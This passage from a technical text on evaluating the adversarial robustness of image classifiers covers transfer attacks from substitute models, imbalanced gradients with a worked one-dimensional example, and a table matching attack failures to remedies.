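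Another possibility is to attack a substitute model that has useful gradients and test the resulting images on the real model. Minimum-norm attacks are poorly suited to this because they stop just past the substitute's boundary, and the real model's boundary may be slightly farther away. Pintor and colleagues give this as the reason DeepFool's images transferred poorly to the compression defence, which had 74% robust accuracy against them.

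A better plan is to use a fixed-budget attack to find images that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. Any of these images that also fools the real model is a valid starting point for HopSkipJump, or for the Brendel–Bethge attack if the real model's gradient is useful near the boundary. The transferred perturbation may be much larger than necessary, but the second attack can shrink it.

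### Imbalanced gradients

An attack can also fail although every gradient is correct, smooth and of normal size. The gradient of the margin is the difference between two gradients:

$$\nabla L = \nabla f_y - \nabla f_j.$$

If the true class's gradient $\nabla f_y$ is much longer than the rival's $\nabla f_j$, the attack mainly lowers the true class's score. It may then miss a closer misclassified input that it could reach by raising the rival's score. The reverse can happen when $\nabla f_j$ is much longer. Researchers call such gradients imbalanced.

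Take a classifier with one input, no limits on its value, and the scores

$$f_y(x) = 1 - 0.3\tanh(10x), \qquad f_j(x) = -2x.$$

At $x = 0$, the true score has slope −3 and the rival score has slope −2, so the margin has slope −1. Small steps move the search to the right, where the true score soon stops falling. The search settles at about $x = 0.066$, with a margin of 0.96. The nearest error is 0.65 to the left, because the rival score keeps rising in that direction.

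The gradient at the start is not zero, the loss varies by only 0.05% within 0.001, and a finite-difference check with short steps finds no error in the gradient. The attack without a size limit would reveal a problem here if it took small steps. But if the model also had a more distant error that the attack could reach by moving right, the attack would report the longer distance without revealing the problem.

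A simple remedy is to follow one score's gradient first and then return to the full margin. In the example, raising the rival score moves the search left. Beyond −0.066, the full margin also decreases leftward, so an ordinary attack can finish the search. The attacker should try this with each score in turn and keep the shorter perturbation.

Smoothing would help here only if the noise were wide. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the expected slope at the start is −0.48, which still sends the search right. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it is +0.18, and the search moves left. The loss has no fine ripples to remove, so averaging works only because the noise extends past the region where the true score dominates.

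### Choosing a remedy

The next table lists the first remedy to try for each symptom. A model can have several problems at once, so the attacker should repeat the tests after each change and keep the smallest successful perturbation from all runs.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy | Should smoothing help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best distance is still falling when the attack ends | Too few steps or poor settings | More steps; a different step size or $\gamma$ | No |
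| The gradient is zero with probabilities but not with raw scores | Saturated softmax | The margin between raw scores | Rarely needed |
| The gradient is zero or missing because of one component | Rounding, compression or another non-differentiable operation | BPDA | Averaged gradients usually don't; estimates from loss values may |
| The gradient is zero near the original image but not near the boundary | Flat start | A misclassified starting image and the Brendel–Bethge attack | Only if the noise reaches past the flat region |
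| Gradients at nearby copies disagree | Rough loss | Smoothing, compared with APGD at equal cost | Yes, if the noise is wide enough and jumps don't dominate |
| The same image gets different answers | Random model | Averaging over passes and repeated success tests | Yes, if the expected loss is also rough |
| Different starts, classes or losses give very different distances | Poor local solutions | Restarts, target classes and APGDmin with both losses | Sometimes |
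| An attack without gradients finds closer errors | Gradients with little information | HopSkipJump, or a start transferred from another model | Uncertain |
| No alarm, but following one score first gives a shorter distance | Imbalanced gradients | Each score separately, then the full margin | Only with wide noise |
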